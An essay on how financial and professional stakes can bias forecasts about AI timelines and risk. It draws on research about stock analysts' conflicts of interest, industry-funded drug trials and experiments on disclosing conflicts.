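# Financial and professional conflicts of interest in AI forecasts

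## What a conflict of interest is and how it can change a forecast

A person has a conflict of interest when they have a duty to judge accurately, or claim to do so, and also gain from one particular judgment. Medicine, law, accounting and finance have had rules about these conflicts for decades. Forecasting about artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same problem but has few rules of its own. Those who forecast when very capable AI will arrive, or how dangerous it will be, include founders of AI companies, makers of AI chips, fund managers, academics with books to sell, and charities whose donors worry about AI. Governments and investors base decisions partly on these forecasts.

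The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medical ethics. In *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, Dennis Thompson (2009) separates the primary interest, which is the purpose of a professional's work (such as a patient's welfare or sound research), from secondary interests such as money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. A conflict exists when circumstances create a substantial risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a judgment about the primary one. A forecaster's primary interest is accuracy, and the secondary interest is their stake, meaning what they gain or lose if listeners believe the forecast or if it comes true.

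On this definition, a conflict of interest is a set of circumstances. It exists whether or not the stake swayed anybody, and pointing one out does not accuse anyone of dishonesty. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for American medicine, gives a practical reason for leaving motives aside: outsiders can seldom establish them. Thompson adds that decision makers do not always know their own motives. It is therefore much easier to tell whether a forecaster has a stake than whether the stake changed the forecast. Whether the forecast is right is a separate question, since a person can exaggerate and still turn out to be correct.

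### What the forecasts are about

Most of the forecasts in dispute concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Definitions differ. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, use the term for systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They list other definitions that turn on matching the best human experts, on pursuing goals independently, or on automating AI research itself. (Their review carries a disclosure of its own: language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the text, under human direction and checking.)

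A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or some other stated level of AI will arrive. A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Both are hard to compare between people because they may have different events or deadlines in mind.

### What a forecaster may have at stake

Eight kinds of stake recur among people who forecast AI:

- Equity: shares in an AI company, a chip maker or a fund rise when investors expect more from AI.
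- Fundraising: a founder or fund manager in search of capital needs investors to believe in a large return.
- Contracts: consultants, evaluators and suppliers earn fees from clients who take a forecast seriously.
- Grants: researchers and charities depend on funders who think their problem important.
- Sales: customers buy chips and software partly for what they expect AI to become.
- Audience: books, newsletters and lectures sell better with a striking forecast, or with one that readers already favour.
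- Professional reputation: someone who has publicly predicted one outcome loses standing if another arrives.
- Organisational mission: a body founded to build AGI, or to prevent its dangers, has less reason to exist if AGI is far off.

Rules on conflicts of interest focus on money. Thompson says this is because money is easier to measure and compare than other interests, not because it corrupts more. *Beyond Money*, an article on conscientious objection among doctors, argues that a moral commitment may be a stronger source of conflict than money, because it affects both a person's integrity and their standing among people who share the belief. The argument applies to anyone who has spent a career on AGI, whether as an engineer pursuing its promise or a campaigner warning of its dangers.

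Mission is harder to classify than the other interests in the list. The National Academies distinguish a conflict of interest from a conflict of obligation, in which two legitimate duties clash and neither automatically takes priority. A charity's director could say that preventing catastrophe is a duty and not a private gain, and a chief executive could say the same of loyalty to shareholders. Both would have a point about blame, but the listener wants an accurate forecast, and a duty puts accuracy at the same risk as private gain does.

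Conflicts also vary in severity. Thompson considers a conflict more severe when the stake is large by the standards of the profession, the relationship is long and close, the professional has wide discretion, and nobody independent reviews the result. AI forecasters have wide discretion and little independent review, whoever they are. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has a track record in predicting AGI, because it has not arrived, and that single teams or individuals typically produce the influential models without anyone systematically trying to reproduce the results.

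### Four routes from a stake to a forecast

The simplest way a conflict of interest can change a forecast is strategic distortion, in which forecasters state a number they do not believe because of its effect on listeners. Evidence of this would be a mismatch between the public forecast and what the forecaster says or does elsewhere, such as an internal memo that gives a later date, testimony under oath that differs from an interview, or personal investments that make no sense if the public forecast is sincere. Giving different audiences different dates in the same month would also count, provided that the definition of AGI stayed the same.

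In motivated reasoning, a person sincerely reaches the conclusion he or she has reason to want, by examining unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports an experiment that separates this from strategic distortion. Participants in groups of four played the buyer of a company, the seller, and an agent for each. The agents first advised their clients openly, then each gave the experimenters a confidential valuation. They earned a $3 bonus if it was within $3 million of the valuation reached by a panel of eight professors, which was $14 million. Agents who had only been exaggerating to help their clients therefore had a reason to give their real estimate. Yet the sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought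 their role had lowered their valuation by about $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

The agents' private valuations did not differ significantly according to whether they earned a flat fee, earned a share of the deal or hoped for future business. The sums were a few dollars and the groups were small, so this result does not show that a large shareholding is harmless. The experiment does suggest that working for one side can bias a sincere estimate even when no money depends on it. If so, an employee of an AI company who owns no shares is still not a neutral judge of AI, and neither is an employee of a charity that campaigns against such companies. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this process "moral seduction" and use it to explain why professionals are often unaware of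 how far a conflict has compromised them.

A forecaster can also believe every number they state and still mislead through their choice of what to define and publish. A company can adopt an easier definition of AGI as its deadline approaches, or release only the test on which its system did well. The same kind of choice can affect the measurements from which people extrapolate. Sarma and colleagues describe how OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Detecting this kind of selection requires unpublished information about the definitions a forecaster used earlier, the questions they dropped and the results they did not release.

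The last way a conflict of interest can change a forecast is through employers and funders choosing whom to support. Suppose five analysts put the chance of AGI by a certain year at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent, and a funder pays only the top two to publish. The published forecasts average 45 per cent, while all five average 30, even though no analyst has changed their estimate. Something similar happens without a funder, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to found AI companies, buy AI shares or join safety organisations, so their belief leads to their stake.

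To tell selection from motivated reasoning, researchers have to follow the same people over time. If staff held their present timelines before they were hired, the job did not create those timelines. If their forecasts move towards the employer's after they join, and move back when they leave, motivated reasoning becomes the better explanation. A survey taken at one time that finds people with shares expect AGI sooner than people without them fits either explanation.

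### The simplest model

Let θ (theta) stand for the number a forecaster believes and b for the amount that the stake adds. A forecaster who gains from a higher number reports

r = θ + b.

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 30 per cent chance that AGI arrives by 2035, but adds 20 points and announces 50 per cent. A listener who knows the forecaster added 20 points can subtract them and recover the original estimate, while a credulous listener believes the chance is 50 per cent.

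Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, study how such inflation persists when some listeners see through it. In one version of their model, the speaker cares about the average response of a mixed audience. Suppose a forecaster's real estimate is 30, but they want the audience's average belief to be 40. If half the audience is credulous, the forecaster can announce 50, because half will believe 50 and the rest will work back to 30. If only a quarter is credulous, the forecaster has to announce 70. So a more sceptical public can lead to more inflated claims. Listeners who expect 20 points of padding will also misread an honest forecaster, taking a truthful 30 to mean 10.

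Readers can subtract a forecaster's inflation exactly only if the scale has no upper limit, and probabilities stop at 100%. Near that limit, forecasters with different beliefs run out of room to inflate and give similar numbers. Information is also lost when forecasters can say anything without penalty and listeners don't take them at their word. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses this case and finds that the speaker in effect reveals only a range containing the true value, which is closer to saying "soon" than to naming a year.

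A forecast is harder to interpret when the listener does not know b. Suppose the forecaster may have added 20 points or nothing, and both seem equally likely. An announcement of 50 then fits a belief of 30 or 50. If those two beliefs seemed equally plausible beforehand, the best guess is 40, which is wrong by ten points either way. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, prove more generally that a financial analyst cannot fully reveal their information if investors have any uncertainty about the analyst's incentives.

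The forecaster might instead gain from a lower number and have taken 20 points off, so the belief behind the 50 could be 30, 50 or 70. If all three are equally likely, the best guess is the stated 50, with no correction for bias, but that guess is wrong by 20 points in two cases out of three. *Reporting Bias* (Nguyen, 2015) sets out a similar case, Fischer and Verrecchia's model of company earnings reports, in which managers may want to push the share price up or down and investors cannot tell which. The more uncertain investors are about the motive, the less the price responds to reported earnings.

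The model assumes that the stake does not affect θ, the forecaster's belief, which is true only of strategic distortion. In motivated reasoning, the stake changes the belief itself, and a forecaster cannot disclose a bias b that he or she does not know about.

### Why a stake does not fix the direction

In AI, the sign of b is often the hardest part to know, because the same shareholder in an AI company can benefit from different claims in front of different audiences. Telling investors that AGI is coming soon supports a high valuation, and telling a hospital that the product is safe helps to sell it. Telling legislators that the technology is dangerous advertises its power and may encourage licensing rules that a large company can afford but a small rival cannot. Any of these claims can also backfire. Sarma and colleagues observe that optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent but also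 signal urgency to regulators, so the same forecast can raise the value of the shares and lead to rules that lower it.

Other camps face the same ambiguity. A safety charity gains from forecasting that AI is dangerous, but donors have no reason to give if the forecast is so bleak that nothing can help. A sceptic with a start-up built on a rival method gains from forecasting that current systems will fail, but still needs investors to believe that some kind of AI will be profitable.

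A critic who chooses the audience after seeing a forecast can attribute any forecast to some conflict of interest. The accusation is meaningful only if the critic says, before seeing the forecast, who the forecaster's audience is, what the forecaster stands to gain from them, and in which direction that would bias the forecast.

### How far current timelines differ

The estimates below, which Sarma and colleagues collected in early 2026, are decades apart.

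| Who or what produced the estimate | What has to happen | Central estimate | Earlier estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of some leading AI companies | AGI, on their own definitions | within one to four years | – |
| Metaculus, a website that pools users' forecasts | AGI, on the site's own criteria | about 2033 | about 2070 (in 2020) |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | machines outperform people at every task | 2047 | 2060 (in 2022) |
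| The same survey | full automation of labour | 2116 | 2164 (in 2022) |
| Sceptics who think a new approach to AI is necessary | AGI | 2050s or later | – |

The company leaders at the top of the table have the largest financial stakes of anyone listed, and Sarma and colleagues warn of a circle in which corporate forecasts and corporate spending appear to confirm each other. But researchers in a single survey gave dates 69 years apart in answer to two different questions, a much wider gap than the one between the company leaders' dates and the researchers' 2047. Metaculus has to set criteria that someone can check, which probably makes its date earlier than it would be under a broader definition. The gap between two forecasters' dates is therefore weak evidence of bias unless both are forecasting the same event.

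Even if forecasters agreed on which event they were predicting, much of their disagreement would remain. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about both timelines and risk. These colleagues share an employer and often have similar financial and professional interests, so those interests are unlikely to explain why they disagree.

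## Stock analysts whose employers sell the shares they rate

Researchers can measure how a stake affects forecasts only if they have many forecasts of the same kind, some from people with the stake and some from people without it, about events that have since happened. Nobody can assemble such a collection for AGI, but stock analysts produce one through their work. They publish many dated opinions, and several analysts often cover the same company. Researchers can check these opinions against the company's later earnings and share price.

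Many analysts work for investment banks, which also manage sales of new shares. When a company first sells shares to the public, in an initial public offering (IPO), it pays a bank to act as underwriter, which involves investigating the company, setting the price and finding buyers. A few weeks later, the bank's analyst may advise investors on whether to buy the same shares. Researchers call an analyst "affiliated" if their employer earns fees from the company they analyze.

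*Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) describes how banks paid analysts in the 1990s. Pay depended partly on revenue and partly on reputation, which depended heavily on an annual poll of more than 750 money managers and institutions. Analysts who helped win underwriting business could receive bonuses two to four times as large as those of other analysts. In surveys of executives whose companies had gone public, about 75% named the bank's research department and its analyst's reputation as key factors in choosing a lead underwriter. A Morgan Stanley memo, which the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 1992, described a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

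### Buy recommendations on newly issued shares

Michaely and Womack studied 391 American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. They found 214 new "buy" recommendations in the year after the offerings, 112 from analysts at the lead underwriters and 102 from analysts at other firms. The table shows the recommended shares' average performance relative to companies of similar size.

| Period | Lead underwriter's analyst recommended the shares | Another firm's analyst recommended them |
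|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| From the recommendation to three months later | +3.6% | +12.5% |
| From the recommendation to twelve months later | −5.3% | +13.1% |

Analysts whose bank had underwritten a company's IPO made much worse recommendations about it than other analysts did, even though an underwriter learns a great deal about a company while preparing its IPO. They tended to recommend the shares after the price had fallen, when the company most needed support, while other analysts tended to recommend shares that were already rising. For twelve of the fourteen banks that recommended both their own clients and other banks' clients, the other banks' clients did better over the following year, so lack of skill does not explain the gap.

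Investors seem to have allowed for some of the bias, since prices rose less when the recommendation came from the underwriter. But that initial difference was 1.7 percentage points (not statistically significant on its own), while the gap after a year was 18.4 points, so investors applied about a tenth of the discount that would have been justified. Part of their error was giving independent analysts too little credit, since the shares those analysts recommended went on to beat similar companies by 13%. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because returns on new shares vary widely. It falls to 15.5 points once Michaely and Womack allow for company size, timing and industry.

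These results show a bias but not its cause. A company may hire the bank that already thinks most highly of it, in which case the underwriter's analyst is sincere but wrong. An analyst who has spent months preparing an offering may also become attached to the original valuation. Michaely and Womack asked 26 finance professionals to choose between two explanations, sincere over-optimism and a strategic wish to protect the bank's relationships. Twenty-three chose the strategic explanation, including 10 of the 13 who worked in investment banking. For the bankers this was a statement against interest, meaning a claim that harms the speaker's own position if people believe it, although they were still guessing at other people's motives.

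### Favourable recommendations with cautious forecasts

*Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007, revised 2014) tests whether analysts' optimism is sincere or strategic by comparing their recommendations on a company's shares with their forecasts of its earnings for the year. An analyst who sincerely overrates the company should be too favourable in both, while one who distorts strategically has reason to treat them differently. A "buy" recommendation pleases the company's managers and brings in small investors. A high earnings forecast is less welcome, because managers like to announce that they have beaten the forecast, and large investors who rely on it will hold a bad miss against the analyst.

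In American data from 1994 to 2008, 63% of affiliated analysts' recommendations were "buy" or "strong buy", compared with 54% of other analysts'. Their earnings forecasts were, if anything, lower than other analysts'. Affiliated analysts also kept favourable recommendations in place about 36 days longer, but updated their earnings forecasts just as quickly.

The main test compares recommendations and forecasts that the same analyst issued on the same company on the same day. Malmendier and Shanthikumar included only analysts who were affiliated with some of the companies they covered and unaffiliated with others, so differences in personality or talent are unlikely to explain the result. When these analysts were unaffiliated with a company, more favourable recommendations came with slightly more optimistic forecasts, but the link was not statistically significant. When they were affiliated,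 more favourable recommendations came with more pessimistic forecasts. The effect is significant at the 5% level on a one-sided test, which is moderate evidence.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar explain in a 2009 draft that the test can give evidence of strategy but cannot rule it out. A negative link between the two opinions points to strategy, because sincere enthusiasm cannot easily produce one. A positive link does not prove honesty, because an analyst may exaggerate the merits of a company that he or she also likes.

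Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that affiliated analysts were also less optimistic in their forecasts of long-term growth. This is evidence against one innocent explanation for the mismatch, that the analysts expected a poor year followed by a strong decade.

They then used the gap between recommendation and forecast to classify individual analysts. In 56% of same-day pairs the recommendation was more optimistic than the forecast, which they read as a sign of widespread strategic distortion. But random differences would produce roughly half, so this figure alone is weak evidence. The behaviour's persistence is stronger evidence, since an analyst who had issued such a pair on a company had a 62% chance of doing so next time, compared with 49% for an analyst who had not. Including older recommendations that the analyst had left in place changes the figures to 75% and 34%. These are almost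 the same for affiliated and unaffiliated analysts, so an analyst's past conduct on a stock predicted distortion that the employer's business ties did not reveal.

### Which investors discount

The strategy works only if some investors take recommendations at face value. Malmendier and Shanthikumar looked for such investors in New York Stock Exchange records from 1993 to 2002, treating trades of up to $20,000 as those of small investors and trades above $50,000 as those of large ones. Both groups bought more after an upgrade. Large investors reacted less when the analyst was affiliated, but small investors did not, which agrees with the pair's earlier work on the same question. Small investors also tended to buy after any new earnings forecast, whether it had gone up or down, while large investors responded to the direction of the change.

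An analyst addressing both groups has the same kind of mixed audience as the speaker in Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani's model, who gains by exaggerating even though some listeners see through it.

It is less clear how much harm this does across the whole stock market. Agrawal and Chen (2012), in *Analyst Conflicts and Research Quality*, report from a companion study that share prices moved less when more conflicted analysts changed their recommendations, even during the boom of the late 1990s. The shares' performance over the next year was unrelated to the size of the conflict, which suggests that the investors who set prices were not systematically misled. That study covered companies in general, whereas the shares in Michaely and Womack's sample were new to the market. About half of the companies in their sample that received any recommendation received only one, so investors had little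 to compare it with.

### Next quarter's earnings and long-term growth

Agrawal and Chen's main study compares more than 170,000 forecasts of quarterly earnings with more than 38,000 forecasts of long-term earnings growth, usually over three to five years. About 3,000 analysts made these forecasts between 1994 and 2003, covering some 7,400 American companies. Agrawal and Chen measured conflict by how much of the employer's revenue came from investment banking and how much came from brokerage, the commissions that clients pay when they trade. An individual analyst's forecast can hardly change these shares, which makes it less likely that the forecast caused the conflict rather than the reverse.

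For quarterly earnings, they found no systematic link between either source of revenue and the accuracy or bias of the forecasts. This held even for technology companies and for the late 1990s, where they had expected the worst conflicts. Long-term growth forecasts were linked to brokerage commissions but not, in the full sample, to investment banking. These forecasts were about 0.82 percentage points a year higher at an employer three-quarters of the way up the range of dependence on commissions than at one a quarter of the way up. The typical forecast was 16%. Over five years, the extra growth would leave earnings about 3.6% higher, which is a modest exaggeration, although share valuations can be sensitive to small changes in expected growth.

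Commissions reward optimism because anyone can buy a share after good news, but most investors can sell after bad news only if they already own it. Commissions also reward activity. Agrawal and Chen found that analysts at firms more dependent on commissions revised their quarterly forecasts more often and by larger amounts, and that their bold revisions improved accuracy less than other analysts' bold revisions did. A stake can therefore affect how often someone issues a new forecast as well as what they predict.

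Agrawal and Chen offer two explanations for the difference between short-term and long-term forecasts. One is that the next earnings announcement exposes a distorted quarterly forecast within weeks, whereas an analyst can quietly revise a five-year forecast long before anyone checks it. The other is that analysts may distort long-term growth forecasts because growth has more influence on what investors will pay. Their data do not show which is right. The effect also depends on the type of conflict. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that analysts with underwriting ties were less optimistic about long-term growth than their peers, so a long horizon alone does not lead analysts with a conflict to inflate their forecasts.

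Reputation does not fully protect short-term forecasts either. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed analysts as they changed jobs. More accurate forecasters were more likely to move up to a prestigious firm, but among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus also did better. Accuracy mattered less and optimism mattered more for the careers of analysts covering shares their employer had underwritten. The same shift occurred across the profession during the stock market boom. Selecting for optimistic analysts can therefore make published research more optimistic, even if no individual analyst changes their outlook.

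### What happened when the rules changed

In November 1999 Jack Grubman, a telecommunications analyst at Salomon Smith Barney, raised his rating of AT&T from "hold" to "strong buy", apparently to help his employer win the company's banking business. Regulators cited his conduct, among other cases, when ten of the largest Wall Street firms agreed to a $1.4 billion settlement in April 2003. Of that, $430 million was for independent research for investors. According to Agrawal and Chen, the settlement barred analysts from joining bankers on sales presentations and gave research departments separate supervisors. Firms had to base analysts' pay on the quality of their research instead of the banking business it brought in, and had to disclose banking ties in their reports.

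In *The Consequences to Analyst Involvement in the IPO Process*, Dambra, Field and colleagues (2018) review what followed this settlement and similar stock exchange rules. Most studies found that research became less optimistic, especially among affiliated analysts, but also that recommendations became less informative and forecasts less accurate. Reducing bias therefore did not necessarily leave investors better informed. The effects of each reform are hard to separate because regulators had recently stopped companies from giving selected analysts information before the public, and the way exchanges quoted prices had also changed. In one of the reviewed studies, Corwin and colleagues compared banks that regulators had punished with banks they had not. They attributed the fall in optimism at the punished banks to the penalties and reputational damage, and found little sign that the new rules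 on analysts' conduct had contributed.

A later change in the law gave Dambra and colleagues a cleaner test. In April 2012 the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act let affiliated analysts take part again in IPOs of companies with annual revenue below $1 billion. They could attend pitch meetings, sit in on the bank's investigation of the company and talk to prospective investors before the sale. The ban on tying their pay to banking revenue stayed in place. The Act did not affect analysts at firms outside the underwriting group or analysts of larger companies, so both could serve as comparison groups. The main analysis covers 506 companies that went public between 2004 and 2014 and had both affiliated and unaffiliated analysts.

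Affiliated analysts' first earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to those of the comparison groups, by 0.42% of the share price, or about half a standard deviation, even though the analysts now had more contact with managers and learned more about the business. Their optimism rose by a similar amount. Share prices also reacted less to their reports, a sign that some investors had noticed. But others had not, and people who bought shortly after the first affiliated report and held the shares until the company next announced its earnings trailed the market by 3.68% on average. Before the Act, the equivalent figure for companies in this size group was 0.32%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Dambra and colleagues think the losers were mostly small investors buying from institutions, though they infer this from earlier research and did not observe who traded.

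These were forecasts for the nearest quarter, where Agrawal and Chen had found no link with conflicts. Agrawal and Chen, however, tested whether an analyst worked for a firm with a large banking business, and used the last forecast before each result. Dambra and colleagues studied a direct relationship with one client, and used the first forecast for a company with almost no history on the stock market. Forecasting a result that will soon be known evidently does not prevent distortion when the relationship is close and the audience has little other information.

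### Applying the evidence to AI forecasts

In all of this research, forecasts were most distorted where being wrong harmed the forecaster least. A prediction that an AI system will reach a certain score on a named test by next June resembles a quarterly earnings forecast. A prediction of AGI within ten years is closer to a forecast of long-term growth, and a loose definition of AGI makes it even harder to check, because the forecaster can dispute whether AGI has arrived even after the date has passed. A record of reliable forecasts about test scores does not show that a forecaster is unbiased about AGI.

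An analyst's recommendations can be compared with the same analyst's earnings forecasts. The nearest equivalent in AI is to compare an executive's interviews, advice to customers and statements in a share prospectus, where misleading investors carries legal liability. As with analysts, agreement between the statements would not prove that the executive was sincere.

After the JOBS Act, the analysts in Dambra and colleagues' study gained access to inside knowledge and a closer relationship with the client at the same time, and their forecasts got worse. People often argue that AI laboratory staff deserve more trust because they see systems before the public does. They may well know more, but we can only learn whether knowledge outweighs bias by checking forecasts, and laboratory staff have few checkable forecasts about AGI.

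Conflicts of interest are easier to study in stock ratings than in AI forecasts. Researchers knew in advance which way an underwriter's analyst would lean, but it is often unclear which way the owner of an AI company would lean. Researchers could also compare underwriters' analysts with unaffiliated ones. Most unaffiliated analysts worked for firms that earned commissions, so they were not free of interests, but they lacked the stake under study. Among well-known AI forecasters, it is difficult to find a group that lacks a stake and is otherwise similar.

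The sizes of these effects cannot be applied to AI forecasts, because a gap of 18 percentage points in share returns cannot be converted into years on a timeline or points of p(doom). Michaely and Womack could estimate that gap because they had 214 recommendations and the price of every share a year later. AGI will arrive only once, if it does, and one outcome is not enough to tell whether a forecaster who got it wrong was biased or unlucky.

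## Drug trials paid for by the manufacturer

A drug company has more control over the evidence about its product than a bank has over a client's share price. It often chooses the question, pays for the trial and employs some of the people who write up the results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 329 of 409 industry-sponsored trials had at least one author with an industry affiliation.

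Cochrane, an international organisation that compiles medical evidence, publishes the review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. The 2017 update, by Lundh and colleagues, combines 75 papers on how this control affects the results. The papers compared studies sponsored by drug and medical device manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors. The risk ratios below show how much more often each outcome occurred in the manufacturers' studies.

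| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

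A ratio of 1.27 would mean that if 60 in every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 76 in every 100 manufacturer-funded studies did. Lundh and colleagues rate the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions. The figure for harms is too imprecise to support a conclusion.

Poor methods do not explain the gap. Researchers running manufacturers' studies were no worse at assigning patients to treatments at random, following them up or reporting the outcomes they had planned to measure, and they were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). Lundh and colleagues conclude that there is an industry bias that standard checks on trial quality do not detect.

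These comparisons use existing studies, whose sponsors were not assigned at random. Companies may drop weak drugs early and pay for large trials only of promising ones, so some of their extra successes may reflect better drugs. Better drugs would not explain why the conclusions of company-funded studies matched their results less often, though only six papers looked at that.

Later studies of particular fields are less clear. In *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*, 85% of industry-funded trials had a positive main result, compared with 67% of the others. The figures were 85% and 71% among trials that compared the drug with another active treatment, and 89% and 80% among those that compared it with a placebo or no treatment. Neither of these smaller gaps was statistically significant, but only 37 trials had no industry funding, so the analysis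 could easily have missed a real difference. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found no link between industry involvement and the size of the treatment effect in cardiovascular trials. Its comparison group was also small, since industry had funded 88% of the trials.

### How an honest trial can favour its sponsor

A sponsor can bias the evidence without falsifying any data, most simply by choosing what to compare the drug with. Suppose an established drug helps 50% of patients, a placebo helps 30% and a new drug helps 45%. A trial against the placebo would show the new drug ahead by 15 percentage points, while a trial against the established drug would show it five points behind. Both results would be accurate, but a doctor deciding which drug to prescribe needs the second, and the manufacturer would rather pay for the first.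 *Comparative Effectiveness Research*, a study of trials on the American register ClinicalTrials.gov, found that fewer than a quarter tested a treatment against an active alternative.

A company that does compare its drug with an active alternative can choose a non-inferiority trial, in which the new drug succeeds if it is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. According to the cardiovascular study, industry-sponsored trials are especially likely to report favourable results when they have this design.

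Choosing which outcome to emphasise gives a sponsor another way to make its drug look effective. If a drug does nothing and a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. The company can then write mainly about that outcome without fabricating any data. It can also choose which patients to count. *Negative pressure wound therapy* reviews a treatment for which one manufacturer sponsored about two thirds of the randomised trials. Among the practices that critics associate with industry funding, it lists selective use of "per protocol" analyses, which leave out patients who did not follow the treatment plan. Some of those patients may have stopped because the treatment was not working.

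Finally, a company can decide not to publish. If it runs six small trials of a useless drug and publishes only the two that happened to go well, readers see two successes. *How Much Participant Outcome Data Is Missing from Sight* followed 308 trials that researchers had submitted to a German ethics committee and found that 141 remained unpublished. But commercial funding was more common among the published trials than among the unpublished ones, so companies are not the only ones who leave trials unpublished.

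It is hard to say how much each of these choices contributes. Lundh and colleagues found no difference in selective reporting of outcomes, so selective reporting is a less likely explanation than the choice of comparator. Quality checklists mostly assess how well a trial answered its question, so a trial can score well even if the sponsor gained an advantage by choosing the question. Publishing the trial's protocol does not undo that choice. Among the most cited trials, results favoured the sponsor in 90% of those with a public protocol and 84% of those without one, a difference that could be due to chance.

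### Trial results and forecasts

The Cochrane figures measure bias in evidence and don't directly measure bias in forecasts, because a trial reports what happened to patients who have already had the treatment. But trials do include a forecast of a kind. Before recruiting anyone, investigators assume how large the treatment's effect will be and use that assumption to calculate how many patients they need. Anyone can later compare the assumption with the result.

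An assumed treatment effect that turns out too high is evidence of optimism, but it does not show that the sponsor's money caused it. Under the standard sample-size formula, doubling the assumed effect cuts the number of patients needed to a quarter, so an academic with a small grant also has a reason to be optimistic. Both academics and companies usually hope the treatment works. Some investigators instead enter the smallest effect that would matter to patients, which is not a forecast. To isolate the influence of company funding, researchers would have to compare the assumptions of company-funded and publicly funded investigators testing similar treatments.

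Forecasts of a new drug's sales may also prove far too high, either because the forecaster wanted the manufacturer's business or because a rival drug arrived first. Readers can't tell which from the size of the error alone. They need a comparison group of forecasters with no ties to the manufacturer, like the unaffiliated analysts in the stock studies.

### Experiments in which advisers disclosed their stake

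Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of having a stake, because the experimenter randomly assigns who has one. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) used this method in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* to test disclosure, the most common remedy for conflicts of interest. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title gives the full figures.

In the experiment, 147 students acted as either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined jars of coins closely and suggested a value for each. Estimators saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and made their own estimate, earning more the closer they came. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and only some of their estimators knew this. All the advisers also gave the experimenters a private estimate and earned a bonus if it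 was accurate. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and estimate | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
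| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

The stake raised the advisers' suggestions, and disclosing it raised them by another $4. Estimators who knew about the stake moved only about $2.50 further from the advice, a difference that was not statistically significant, and their errors grew. The advisers' private estimates hardly differed between the groups, so most of the inflation was deliberate. In the company-valuation experiment by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, by contrast, the participants' private judgments also shifted.

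Cain offers two reasons why disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect their advice to be discounted, as the speaker does in Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani's model. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which Cain calls moral licensing.

The coin jars are a poor test of whether the estimators discounted the advice enough. Nearly everyone undervalued the coins, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than an honest guess. Cain therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people and four houses in Pittsburgh that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,500, whether or not they disclosed how they were paid. Those paid for high estimates suggested $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it.

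People may discount too little because a number is hard to ignore once they have heard it. In another of Cain's experiments, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

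### Replications and conflicting results

The finding about advisers has held up better than the finding about listeners. *Understanding the (perverse) effects of disclosing conflicts of interest* (Sah, 2019) repeated the main experiment on advisers from *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), again using house prices. Advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose a conflict of interest. Disclosure had little or no effect on listeners' estimates, their accuracy or how much they discounted the advice. When Sah pooled the two experiments, listeners earned less with disclosure than without it.

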